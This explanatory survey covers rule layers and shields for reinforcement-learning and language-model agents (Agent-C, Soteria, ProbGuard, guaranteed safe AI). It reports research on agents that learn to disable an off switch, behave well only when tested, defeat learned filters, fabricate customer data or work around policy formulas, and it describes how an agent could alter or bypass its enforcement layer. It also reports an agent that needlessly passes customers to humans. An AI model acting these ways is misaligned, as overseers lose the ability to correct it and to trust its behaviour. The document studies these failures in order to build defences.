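An agent that loses reward when it is corrected might learn to follow the rule. It might also learn to avoid places where it can be corrected, or to disable whatever corrects it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out which learning algorithms have an incentive to avoid or disable correction.

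They add a function to the ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, it is the probability that the policy chooses a. In a modified-action MDP, something such as a post-shield, a human supervisor or a damaged motor may intervene between the choice and the action.

Algorithms that learn the same policy in an ordinary MDP can learn different ones here. The difference lies in how they estimate the value of an action, Q(s, a). Many of them use an update of the form

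Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. (In practice, each update moves the estimate only part of the way.) What matters is which a′ the algorithm uses.

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, whether or not the agent gets to carry it out.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the policy, again ignoring any correction.
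- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent actually carries out, including any correction.

Langlois and Everitt also considered evolution strategies, which don't use such an update. These methods try many slightly different policies and keep the changes that lead to a higher total reward.

To see why the choice of a′ matters, suppose reaching a goal is worth 10 and the direct route leads through a corridor where a supervisor stops the agent half the time, leaving it with nothing. The agent can first press a button that disables the supervisor's off switch, but this detour reduces the reward by 2. Q-learning values the corridor by its best action, "go forward", which leads to the goal whenever the agent carries it out. The corridor is therefore worth 10 and the detour 8, so the agent doesn't press the button. Empirical Sarsa uses the average outcome in the corridor, which makes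 the direct route worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent presses the button.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small grid world of this kind. In a second grid world, there is a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's subsequent choices with random moves, mostly away from the goal. A well-behaved agent would leave both the off switch and the whisky alone.

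| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | no | no |
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm got both situations right, because they have the same structure. In each, something replaces the actions that the agent chooses. We want the agent to ignore the replacements when they come from a supervisor and to avoid them when they come from whisky. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two cases, so an algorithm takes the replacements into account either in both or in neither.

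The designer can make the distinction by choosing which action the agent observes. If the agent observes the action it chose instead of the one it carried out, the drunken stumbling looks like a property of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, the designer would let the agent observe the action it carried out, so that Q-learning continues to ignore the supervisor.

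A post-shield also becomes part of the environment when the replacement action's reward is recorded under the action the agent proposed, so the agent learns to avoid states where corrections reduce its reward. Punishing the agent for corrections strengthens this incentive. In a grid world where the shield always works, the agent can avoid punishment only by proposing safe actions. In a real system, it might also find that it is corrected less often where a sensor works badly.

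Recording the reward only under the executed action removes much of this incentive from Q-learning. However, the proof that Q-learning ignores corrections requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, and an absolute shield never lets it execute an unsafe action. The agent's estimate for that action then stays at its initial value, so a policy can get stuck proposing actions that the shield always rejects.

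Orseau and Armstrong had earlier proved, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Other researchers later suggested that this was because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation fails, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores corrections.

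Agents can respond to oversight in subtler ways than pressing a button. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In both, it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn one extra point. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

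Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw unsupervised. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task, and it earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

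An agent can deceive a supervisor who judges its policy by its behaviour in tests if it behaves differently elsewhere. It can't deceive a shield that checks only the action itself in this way, because whether an action is unsafe doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. A learned filter, however, can make mistakes that an agent can find and exploit. In a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

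With several agents, corrections can distort learning even if no agent tries to avoid them. If a supervisor makes one car brake, the car behind it may get a poor reward for an action that usually works well, without detecting the cause. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that agents which learn independently can avoid this by discarding experience collected during interruptions, provided they can detect when any agent is interrupted.

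It is less clear how these results apply to current algorithms. Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, the early algorithm REINFORCE, in a separate experiment. They found that it behaved differently from the other four algorithms and left the explanation to future work. PPO is also a policy-gradient method, but the PPO experiments with drones and lava measured rewards and violations, and gave the agent no off switch to disable.

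## How well do rule layers work around language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, running code or directing a robot. An online shop's agent, for example, might chat with customers and call tools to look up orders, cancel them or issue refunds. Engineers can put an enforcement layer between the agent and its tools, but the job differs from shielding a drone. An action is a tool call with arguments such as an order number, so there is no short list of actions to mask. The rules come from a policy written for people, often several pages long, and somebody has to translate it into logic. Engineers usually have no model of the environment, which includes what the customer types next.

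Without a model of the environment, the layer cannot solve a game in advance, so it keeps a history of the agent's calls and checks whether the next one would break a rule. It is therefore not a shield in the strict sense, and it can let the agent reach a dead end. For example, the retail policy of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, lets the agent change the items in a pending order only once. If a customer wants to replace two items and the agent submits only the first, the call breaks no rule, but the agent can no longer make the second change.

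### From a policy sentence to a verdict

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, an enforcement layer that checks tool calls with a logic solver. One of the rules it enforces, taken from a sentence in the τ-bench retail policy, requires the agent to establish the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else.

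In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The researchers first tried this with DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each tool call against the written policy. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking.

For Agent-C, an engineer writes a rule for each tool that the sentence affects. Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists" to ordinary logic. Simplified, the rule for looking up an order is

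∀t: call(t) = order_details(o) → ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_customer ∧ result(t′) = owner(o)

In words, before the agent requests the details of order o, it must have looked up the customer who owns that order. The call history doesn't show who owns an order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database through a function that the tool's developer supplies.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and passes the history and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if they can.

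| Earlier calls | Proposed call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | details of Sofia's order | block |
| customer lookup, "user not found" | details of Sofia's order | block |
| customer lookup, found a different customer | details of Sofia's order | block |
| customer lookup, found Sofia | details of Sofia's order | permit |

Refunds must also go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In another test, a customer who paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, it declined and passed the customer to a human.

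Agent-C works like a post-shield, except that the model generates the replacement action. If the model runs on the engineers' own computers, Agent-C discards the text of the rejected call and has the model generate another from that point, with a penalty for repeating itself. Commercial models don't allow this, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it makes no call and adds an error message to the model's next prompt.

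Some rules concern the future, for example that the agent must close every file it opens. The solver permits opening a file if some possible continuation of the history closes it, even though the closing tool might later fail. This is a weaker condition than in a safety game, where the agent must be able to comply whatever the environment does. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and its guarantee for whole sessions excludes those that end this way.

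Agent-C's guarantee for each individual call is similar to a shield's. It holds for any language model, because Agent-C lets through no call that contradicts the rules. The guarantee assumes that the developer's functions report the database correctly and that no other program changes the data in the meantime.

### Results with Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

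| Model | Retail, no layer | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no layer | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

With Agent-C, every model obeyed the rules in every task. The smaller models improved the most. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-8B obeyed the rules in only 23% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks, compared with 93% and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

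For each setting, the researchers also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Without a rule layer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks (29%), and GPT-5 did so in 4% on average. With Agent-C, neither model carried out any forbidden requests.

Two other layers, AgentSpec and DynaGuard, were less reliable. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 37.4% within the rules under AgentSpec, which checks calls against hand-written conditions, and 9.6% under DynaGuard. On airline tasks with the same model, the agent completed 38.7% within the rules under AgentSpec, slightly more than under Agent-C, but AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of the tasks.

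Agent-C also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a rule layer. When a call is rejected, Agent-C regenerates only that call. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks this way, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C sent the whole prompt again instead.

### Predicting violations from past behaviour

A check on the next action may come too late for an agent in the physical world. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes it has not broken the rule, but it may be too far away to get back in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates this kind of risk in advance.

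ProbGuard learns a simple model from recordings of the agent at work. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 17%. ProbGuard assigns a small positive probability to transitions that are possible but missing from the recordings, so that it doesn't treat rare events as impossible.

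The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. Suppose that when the robot is away with the stove on, it has a 70% chance at each step of returning and finishing safely, a 20% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of breaking the rule. The probability x of an eventual violation satisfies

x = 0.1 + 0.2x

so x = 12.5%, and the chance of staying safe is 87.5%. If the designer has set a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard intervenes now, either by halting the agent or by prompting the model to reconsider.

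In tests of ProbGuard with household agents, prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the original task completion. Halting at the strictest setting reduced it by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. The check took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

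These are predictions, so ProbGuard can miss a violation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues statistically analyze how far the learned chain may be from the true one. But the chain describes both the agent and its surroundings, so if engineers switch to a new language model, the old recordings may no longer represent how the agent behaves. A shield computed only from a model of the environment doesn't have this problem.

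### Verified plans and a way to recover

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dead ends by having the agent plan before it acts. The language model writes a plan in a small programming language, in effect a flowchart of tool calls with branches for different results. The program verifier Dafny then checks every path through it.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. Among other conditions, the policy requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The model's first plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without the check for flown segments, so Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the model. The model gets up to eight attempts. If none is fully verified, Soteria uses the best partly verified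 plan.

Dafny also confirms that the plan cannot get stuck and that every call meets the tool's requirements. It relies on a contract for each tool that specifies these requirements and what the tool guarantees to return. The contracts are a partial model of the environment, so Soteria is closer to a shield than Agent-C is. Unlike a shield, however, Soteria makes a new plan for each request instead of computing a single table that covers every situation.

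The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the history. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must check for flown segments first. The agent also receives the remaining steps of the plan, updated with the results so far, which it can use to find another way to proceed.

The plan can cover obligations that a check on single calls would miss. For example, one rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes. Dafny checks that each successful path in the plan includes this step, and the monitor checks for missing read-backs at the end of the task.

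He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 longer computer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table again shows tasks completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline, no layer | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no layer | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, no layer | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
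| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model. Part of the improvement came from getting a cautious agent to act, because Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when. Without a layer, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one.

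The size of the improvement is uncertain because each figure in the table comes from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

It is also unclear how much the verification contributes. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one. Adding the monitor brought the number to zero. The researchers didn't test their monitor without a plan, which would have shown how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block.

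Enforcing the rules also reduced task completion on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a layer and 18.6% with Soteria, counting tasks in which the agent broke a rule. On the airline tasks, where Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation, the average cost with this model rose from $0.32 to $0.80 per task.

### What "100% conformance" means

Agent-C and Soteria both achieved what their developers call 100% conformance. Every sequence of tool calls satisfied the formulas the researchers had written, but an agent can do that and still break the policy.

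The τ-bench retail policy, for example, requires the agent to list the details of a refund or cancellation and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before going ahead. A tool call doesn't show what the customer typed, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool for recording the customer's agreement, and their formula requires the agent to call it. An agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the formula. None of Soteria's 33 retail formulas covers confirmation.

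A formula can also be weaker than the sentence it represents. The policy permits refunds to an existing gift card, but the condition Kamath and colleagues print checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". A refund to a made-up gift card would go through unless another rule or the refund tool blocked it. One of Soteria's airline rules sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Its formula accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so a passenger with a delayed flight could receive $100.

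An agent may also find a way around a formula, which is the "norm avoidance" that Alcaraz warned about. In one of the airline tests without a layer, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their cancellation formula only requires an earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the reservation and looking it up again before cancelling.

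The policy also has rules about what the agent tells the customer, such as bans on making up information and giving subjective recommendations. Agent-C and Soteria check tool calls, so they don't enforce these rules.

The 100% figures are still meaningful, because Agent-C's tests with hostile customers used a separate list of harmful actions for each task, and the agents carried out none of them. But the scores depend on the formulas, and He and colleagues report that they corrected some formulas and added others while auditing their results.

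### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that blocking unsafe calls did little to help agents finish their tasks safely. The study tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 τ-bench tasks. It compared a plain agent with two versions that had a planner and a verifier, one of which also included the policy's safety rules in the verifier's prompt. Each model ran every task three times in each setup, for 2,970 runs in total.

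The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most setups and 5.3% at best. After at least one intervention, an agent's chance of completing its task ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks. The verifier also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

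The verifier may not have caused these failures. The plain agents completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely, so the verifier could not have lowered that rate by much. Across both models, and counting unsafe successes, 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no other error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of runs with no rejection or error. Recovery was therefore low partly because these models rarely finished any task. The near-zero figure for retail is also based on very few cases, only three for GPT-OSS-20B.

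The verifier was much weaker than a logic solver. It was the same small model as the agent, with a different prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

The verifier also seems to have missed the most common violation. In a separate audit, Sah and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B had used fabricated or unsupported data, such as an invented customer ID, in 93.7% of its retail runs. Two-thirds of those runs had a verifier. Even if every run without a verifier contained such a violation, about nine in ten of the runs with one must have too. That is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate, unless the rate mostly reflects other kinds of violation.

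In one example, a customer was reluctant to give personal details. The agent called the lookup tool with the name John Doe and the zip code 12345, and the tool accepted them.

Agent-C's results suggest that small models can do better with a stricter checker. Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, completed 42.1% of the retail tasks within the rules. But the two studies measured different things. Agent-C's identity rule accepts any email address that leads to the right account, even if the agent guessed it, while Sah and colleagues would count a guess as a violation. They also used a much smaller model to play the customer and limited conversations to 15 or 30 turns.

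The proposed remedy is to reject any identifier that the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. Soteria's rule language can already express part of this, because it can require that a value come from an earlier call. For example, a rule can require a refund amount to derive from the agent's lookup of the reservation.

### Translating written rules into logic

Every layer that enforces a formula depends on someone translating the policy into that formula correctly, because the layer will enforce the formula as written even if the translation is wrong.

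*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this translation is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes planning problems for a computer to solve, had the right meaning. According to the review, such translations are usually grammatical, so a syntax check misses most of the errors.

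We can't infer from that result how often a strong model would misstate a company policy, because a planning problem typically includes a full description of the starting situation and the goal, while a rule such as "identify the customer first" concerns only a few calls. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They also note that the verifier-tax finding comes from a single study.

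In more recent work with a stronger model, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the retail policy, descriptions of the tools and a worked example. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and completed 42.1% of tasks, the same as with the hand-written rules. The researchers describe the generated rules as correct but longer than necessary.

However, one generated rule printed in the paper is weaker than its hand-written counterpart. The hand-written rule lets the agent open a customer's profile only if it belongs to the customer the agent has identified. The generated rule requires only that the agent has identified some customer, so by itself it would then let the agent open anyone's profile. The test used ordinary customers asking about their own orders, so it was unlikely to reveal the difference.

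He and colleagues also had a language model draft Soteria's formulas, then compared the draft with the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing formulas by hand. This took a few hours for each benchmark, and they still found more errors when they examined the agents' behaviour.

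## Where do the guarantees stop for open-ended agents?

A correct formula is only part of what an enforcement layer needs. The theorem behind an absolute shield is conditional:

for every policy π and every environment E that A covers, every shielded run that starts in W satisfies φ

Here φ is the rule and W is the winning region. The abstraction A covers E if it accepts every sequence of events that E can produce. The theorem holds for any policy, so in principle it applies to a language model as well as to a lookup table.

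However, the theorem is about sequences of symbols. Its guarantee protects people only if the deployed system also meets four conditions: every consequential action passes through the layer, the labels are true, the rule captures the harm, and the agent cannot alter the layer. The table shows how well all six conditions hold for a grid world, an aircraft with a safety filter, and a general software agent that can browse the web, write email and run code.

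| Condition | Grid world | Aircraft | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action passes through the layer | yes | yes, for flight commands | only if it has few tools |
| The model covers what the world can do | yes, if it matches the simulator | within stated limits | no |
| The labels are true | yes | usually | for amounts and addresses, not for meaning |
| The rule captures the harm | yes | mostly | rarely |
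| A safe action always exists | a solver can check | usually, but not after every failure | for most prohibitions, not for duties |
| The agent cannot alter the layer | yes | yes, though a pilot may switch it off | only with separate permissions |

An accounting firm might use an office agent to read client files, answer email and run small programs, but forbid it to disclose a client's data.

### Every action through one gate

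In a grid world, the simulator accepts only four moves from the agent. An aircraft's controls are nearly as simple. The policy affects the flight only through a few commands to the engine and control surfaces, and engineers can route them all through one computer.

The office agent has far more ways to act. A layer that checks outgoing email doesn't check calendar invitations, comments in shared documents, or web requests whose addresses contain a client's name. The hardest tool to cover is the one that runs code, because a single tool call can start a program that opens files and contacts other computers a thousand times. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the agent does by a route that bypasses the layer, and one such route is enough to leak a secret.

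Engineers can move the check to the gateway that carries all of the office's network traffic, so that it covers outgoing messages from every program. But the gateway handles packets of data, often encrypted, and cannot easily detect a client's accounts in them. A check inside the email tool has access to the full text but covers only email. The firm can combine the two by having the gateway block everything except the mail server and a few approved sites. This leaves fewer ways around the email check but cuts the agent off from most of the web.

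### A model that covers what can happen

In a grid world, one program can generate both the environment and the shield's model, so the two match. Aircraft engineers cannot do this, but they can state the limits of their safety claim. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes the "operational design domain", which states the conditions and behaviour under which a system should be safe. In aircraft collision avoidance, it includes limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. The safety calculation treats the other aircraft as an opponent that must obey the laws of flight.

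*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a drone may not be able to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. The designer then has to accept a small risk or keep the drone away from other traffic.

The office agent has no comparable limits. A 20-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. The consequences also depend on the recipients, who may forward the message, publish it or combine it with a news story. If the model leaves out these reactions, the guarantee covers only the act of sending. If it allows all of them, any message about a client might reach a competitor, so the agent can never safely write one.

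The layers built for language-model agents mostly avoid this problem by checking calls without predicting what follows, which also limits what they can guarantee. Dantas and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2026 and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. They found no system that gave a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

### The rule the firm can check and the rule it means

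Some labels are exact even for a software agent. A program can compare a recipient's address with a list of the firm's own addresses, and compare each attachment with the files that the firm has marked as confidential. The firm can therefore enforce this rule precisely:

G((send ∧ outside) → ¬marked_file)

Under the written rule, no message to an outside address may contain a marked file. Suppose the client is a bakery chain whose owner is secretly planning to sell it. The table compares the written rule with what the firm means by "do not disclose a client's data".

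| Message | Written rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| The marked accounts, to a journalist | blocks | forbids |
| Three figures from the accounts, typed into an email to a journalist | permits | forbids |
| Advice to the bakery's landlord not to count on a new lease | permits | forbids |
| The marked accounts, to the bakery owner's own address | blocks | allows |
| The marked accounts, to the tax office at the owner's request | blocks | allows |

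The two rules give the same result only for the first message. The firm can fix the last two rows with a list of approved recipients for each file. It could also block any email that repeats a figure from a marked file, but this would stop many ordinary emails that contain common numbers such as 12. Neither change catches the advice to the landlord, which contains nothing from the file. The advice still discloses the sale because the landlord can work out why the bakery's accountant would write it.

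Earlier messages also affect what a reader can infer. Suppose the agent asks an outside consultant about an unnamed client in a town with 40 companies. Five are bakeries, two of those have more than ten shops, and one of those two is family-owned. An email that mentions only one of these facts leaves several candidates, but three emails that each mention a different fact are together enough to identify the client.

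A layer could keep a list of the companies that fit everything the agent has told the consultant so far, much as Carr and colleagues' shield tracked the cells where a robot might be. It would block any message that would leave fewer than three companies on the list. But this works only if the designer knows what the consultant knows. If the consultant has already heard that the client is on Mill Street, the word "bakery" may be enough to identify it.

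A refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose a journalist asks whether each of ten companies is for sale. The agent answers "not as far as we know" nine times, and the layer blocks its reply about the tenth. The missing reply is informative only because of what the agent would have written otherwise. A single run doesn't show that, which is why Schneider found that a monitor cannot enforce a ban on leaks by examining one run. The firm can adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as never commenting on any company's plans. This protects the bakery but stops the agent from denying a false rumour about another client when that client asks it to.

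Another option is to have a second language model judge whether each draft discloses anything. This can catch paraphrases and hints, but the label now has an error rate. Suppose the judge catches 99% of disclosing drafts and the agent rewords each one that fails. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts got through would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

An agent that learns from the judge's rejections may be more likely to get an email draft past it than one that doesn't. Calibrating the judge on past emails, as Dixit and colleagues calibrated a robot's obstacle detector on sample rooms, wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the reworded drafts no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Stopping after two rejections and passing the draft to a person would help more.

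Aircraft have a milder version of the same problem. "Stay above 1,000 feet" is not quite the same as "do not crash", but engineers can measure height directly with an altimeter, and can install several and compare them, whereas they have no instrument that measures disclosure.

### Somewhere safe to go

A solver can check whether an agent in a grid world has a safe action in every state it might reach. An aircraft usually has a safe action, such as a level turn, but after an engine failure it may have only a fallback, such as an emergency landing.

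Unlike the aircraft, which has to keep flying, the office agent can usually obey a prohibition by doing nothing. For example, it can avoid disclosing a file by not sending the email. But once the agent also has duties, doing nothing can break a rule too. If it must submit a tax return by midnight and the tax office has changed to an address that isn't on the approved list, the agent can't meet the deadline without sending the return to an unapproved address. The layer can enforce whichever rule the firm ranks higher, but it can't guarantee both.

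### A layer that stays in place

An agent in a grid world has no action that changes the shield, and a neural network flying an aircraft has no command that rewrites the flight computer. Human pilots, though, may switch off a safety system that annoys them, as the F-16's designers feared.

For the office agent, the layer is a program, and the list of outside addresses and the marks on files are data that some program can edit. If the agent has permission to change them, the theorem still applies to the layer the engineers installed, but that may no longer be the layer that constrains the agent.

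An agent can get around a rule without attacking anything. Suppose it saves a marked file of financial accounts in another format to make a chart. The new file has no mark, so the rule lets the agent send it to anyone. To prevent this, engineers can store the rules and marks where the agent has no write access, and automatically mark every file the agent creates after reading a marked one. This helps, but after a few weeks most of the agent's work will carry the mark, and employees will start asking for exceptions.

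An agent may also have an incentive to remove the layer if corrections reduce its reward, as Langlois and Everitt's off-switch tests illustrate. Separate permissions are useful regardless of why the agent changes the layer.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think engineers can meet these conditions for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A shield's abstraction, safety automaton and game solver are small-scale versions of these parts.

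Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it need not be complete. This definition answers the simplest objection, that nobody can model the whole world. How much detail the model needs depends on the rule and on where people use the system, just as the water tank's shield could ignore the heater. Where feasible, the model should err on the side of including too much.

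Nor does the guarantee have to be absolute. It can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the verifier can use several world models or a probability distribution over them. Suppose engineers give 90% probability to a model in which a plan has a 0.1% risk, and 10% to a model in which it has a 5% risk. The average risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If they don't trust those weights, they can use the worse model and report 5%. Either way, the calculation now includes part of the uncertainty about the world.

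The rest remains outside. Let ε be the verifier's bound on the risk when its assumptions hold, and μ the probability that they don't, because the models omit something, a label is wrong or the rule misses the harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + μ

With ε at one in a million and μ at 1%, the total is about 1%, and a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. So the case for guaranteed safe AI depends mainly on whether engineers can make μ small, and whether they can estimate it at all. A better theorem prover makes ε easier to obtain, but doesn't help predict whether the landlord will guess that the bakery is for sale.

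One way to reduce μ is to have the agent improve its model as it works. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a research agenda for this. An agent would learn a model that predicts what happens next and, at the same time, build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. As new observations arrive, the system would detect, measure and correct departures from the specification. The article argues that this is feasible because researchers have already learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, and have used learned local models to improve policies with a safety guarantee.

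Those results give the agenda some support, but the office agent would still share a problem with every learned shield. An error measured on past experience doesn't bound the error in situations the agent has never met, unless some further assumption connects the two. For a robot, the assumption may be that small changes in position have small effects. A similar assumption fails for language, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

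### Filters for conversation

Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending the control engineer's safety filter to conversations between people and AI systems. They distinguish values, such as helpfulness, which the system tries to optimise, from needs, which are constraints it must always satisfy because a violation could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage. They define safety as keeping the person's critical needs satisfied at all times.

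One example is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Put it in a bowl and microwave it" sounds harmless, but the child may choose a metal bowl. The danger arises one step after the reply, just as a car can become unable to stop some time before it hits anything. A filter should therefore change the reply in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

To express this mathematically, Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game with the state

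z = [s, z_AI, z_H]

where s is the state of the world, z_AI is the system's internal representation of the conversation, and z_H is the person's beliefs and intentions. Both sides' actions change the world:

s′ = f(s, a_AI, a_H)

The AI's action a_AI might be a sentence, and the person's action a_H might be a reply or a purchase. In principle, the filter would check whether the system could still keep the person safe from then on if it used a proposed sentence. If not, the filter would change the sentence only as much as needed to make that possible.

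This fits the disclosure problem better than a rule about attachments does. A model of z_H could represent what the landlord believes before and after reading the email, and the filter could block a draft that makes the sale easy to guess. The filter would also look ahead to the landlord's next question.

But nobody can observe z_H, and nobody knows how a person chooses actions. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore argue that the system should stay safe for any conceivable human behaviour, including "appropriately pessimistic instances". What the filter permits depends on which instances count as appropriate. If the model allows for a child who ignores the word "microwave-safe", no advice about microwaves is safe and the filter has to refuse. If the model includes only responses with a probability of at least 1%, it omits a dangerous response with a probability of 0.5%, which would occur about 5,000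 times in a million such conversations.

Control engineers have struggled for years to guarantee safety around people. Bajcsy and Fisac report that without good models of people, the safest assumptions have been rigidly pessimistic, which often makes machines too cautious even in normal interactions. They think generative AI could help, because language models can already simulate human-like conversations and so might predict how people respond in context. But they say that obtaining assurances under general, context-aware models of human behaviour is still an open problem.

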